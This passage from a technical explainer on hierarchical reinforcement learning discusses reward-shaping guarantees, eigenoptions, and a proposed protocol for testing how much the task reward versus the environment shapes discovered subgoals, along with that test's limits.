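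They also prove that no other change is safe in every environment, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. Other changes may be harmless in a particular environment. For example, raising the penalty for D→F from 10 to 100 doesn't change the best route. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies for a given task.

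An eigenoption's reward, e(s′) − e(s), closely resembles a potential-based reward, but the guarantee doesn't cover it because the guarantee applies to rewards added to the task reward, and an eigenoption is trained without the task reward. The agent's total reward also includes the potential of the state where the option stops. In the original six-state example, an eigenoption that goes from F to A earns 0.46 − (−0.46) = 0.92. If we subtracted the final state's potential, the total would be 0.46 wherever the option stopped, and the agent would have no reason to move.

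The guarantee also doesn't cover a worker under reward hiding, because it too doesn't receive the task reward. It doesn't cover the stopping bonus in a reward-respecting subtask either, because the bonus is never subtracted from the option's return. This is deliberate, since the option would have no separate subgoal if its reward had the same best policy as the whole task.

If the high-level policy learns from the task reward alone and can choose primitive actions, it can still learn to avoid a badly chosen option.

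### Varying the reward and the environment

To find out how much the task reward really influences a method's subgoals, we can change the reward while keeping the environment the same:

1. Fix the states, the possible moves and the length of each episode.
2. Choose several task rewards. At least one should move the goal, one should add a penalty, and one should change the numbers without changing the best behaviour.
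3. Run the discovery method several times with each reward, using different random seeds.
4. Record where the options stop and which states they pass through.
5. Compare the differences between rewards with the differences between seeds.
6. Keep one reward fixed, change the environment, and repeat the comparison.

If episodes end at the goal, moving the goal also changes the environment's dynamics, because the agent can now continue past the old goal. Tse and colleagues avoided this in their exploration tests by using 100-step episodes that didn't end early.

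We can measure the difference between two sets of subgoals, X and Y, as

1 − (number of states in both) / (number of states in either)

Suppose we run a method three times with the reward at F and get the subgoals {D}, {D} and {C, D}. With the reward at B, we get {C}, {C} and {C, D}. The average difference is 1/3 between runs with the same reward and 2/3 between runs with different rewards. This suggests that the reward matters, but three runs per reward aren't enough to be confident. There are only ten ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even the clearest possible separation would occur by chance at least one time in ten.

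Comparing only the subgoals can also miss the reward's effect on the path an option takes. In the cost example, the fast option and the reward-respecting option both stop at F, but only one of them goes through E. For methods with a learned goal space, comparing the states the agent reaches is better than comparing the goals' coordinates, since two networks may give the same state different coordinates.

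We can check a method by doubling every reward, which doesn't change the best behaviour. If the subgoals change, the method is responding to the size of the rewards. Fixed bonuses can cause this. Suppose we multiply all the costs in the six-state example by 10 but leave the stopping bonus at 5. Going from D through E to F is then worth −20 + 5 = −15, while stopping after one move is worth −10, so the option no longer reaches F.

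The reward can also affect subgoals indirectly by changing where the agent goes. To remove this effect, we can repeat the test using the same recorded experience in every run and changing only the rewards. Eigenoptions should then stay the same, apart from arbitrary differences in how the software calculates them. Options based on the default representation should change when we add a penalty, but not when we double a reward that is the same in every state.

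The opposite check is to change the environment while keeping the task fixed. Suppose the task is to go from A to B, and we replace the doorway between C and D with one between A and E. The best solution is still to go straight from A to B. But if all journeys count equally, the betweenness method's subgoals change from C and D to A and E, because they depend only on the layout.

Tse and colleagues came close to running the first half of this test when they compared the same grids with and without penalties. But they measured how many states the agent visited and how much reward it earned, and didn't compare the sets of subgoals. Klissarov and Machado moved the goal and closed most of the hallways at the same time, so their test can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the layout.

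### What the test can't show

Subgoals that change a lot with the reward may still not be useful, because an option can fit one task so closely that it is no help with the next. Subgoals may also change little even when a method uses the reward. For an agent starting in the left-hand room, rewards at E and F both make the doorway useful, so moving the reward between them may leave the subgoals unchanged. The result applies only to the rewards and environments we try.

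The test also doesn't measure how much the subgoals affect the agent's final behaviour. The high-level policy may rarely choose the options, or it may combine very different options to reach the same goal. To measure this effect, we would have to remove or replace the options and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

Finally, the test keeps the designer's other choices fixed, so it can't measure their influence. We would have to vary the goal space, the features and the number of options separately to see how much each one determines what the agent pursues.
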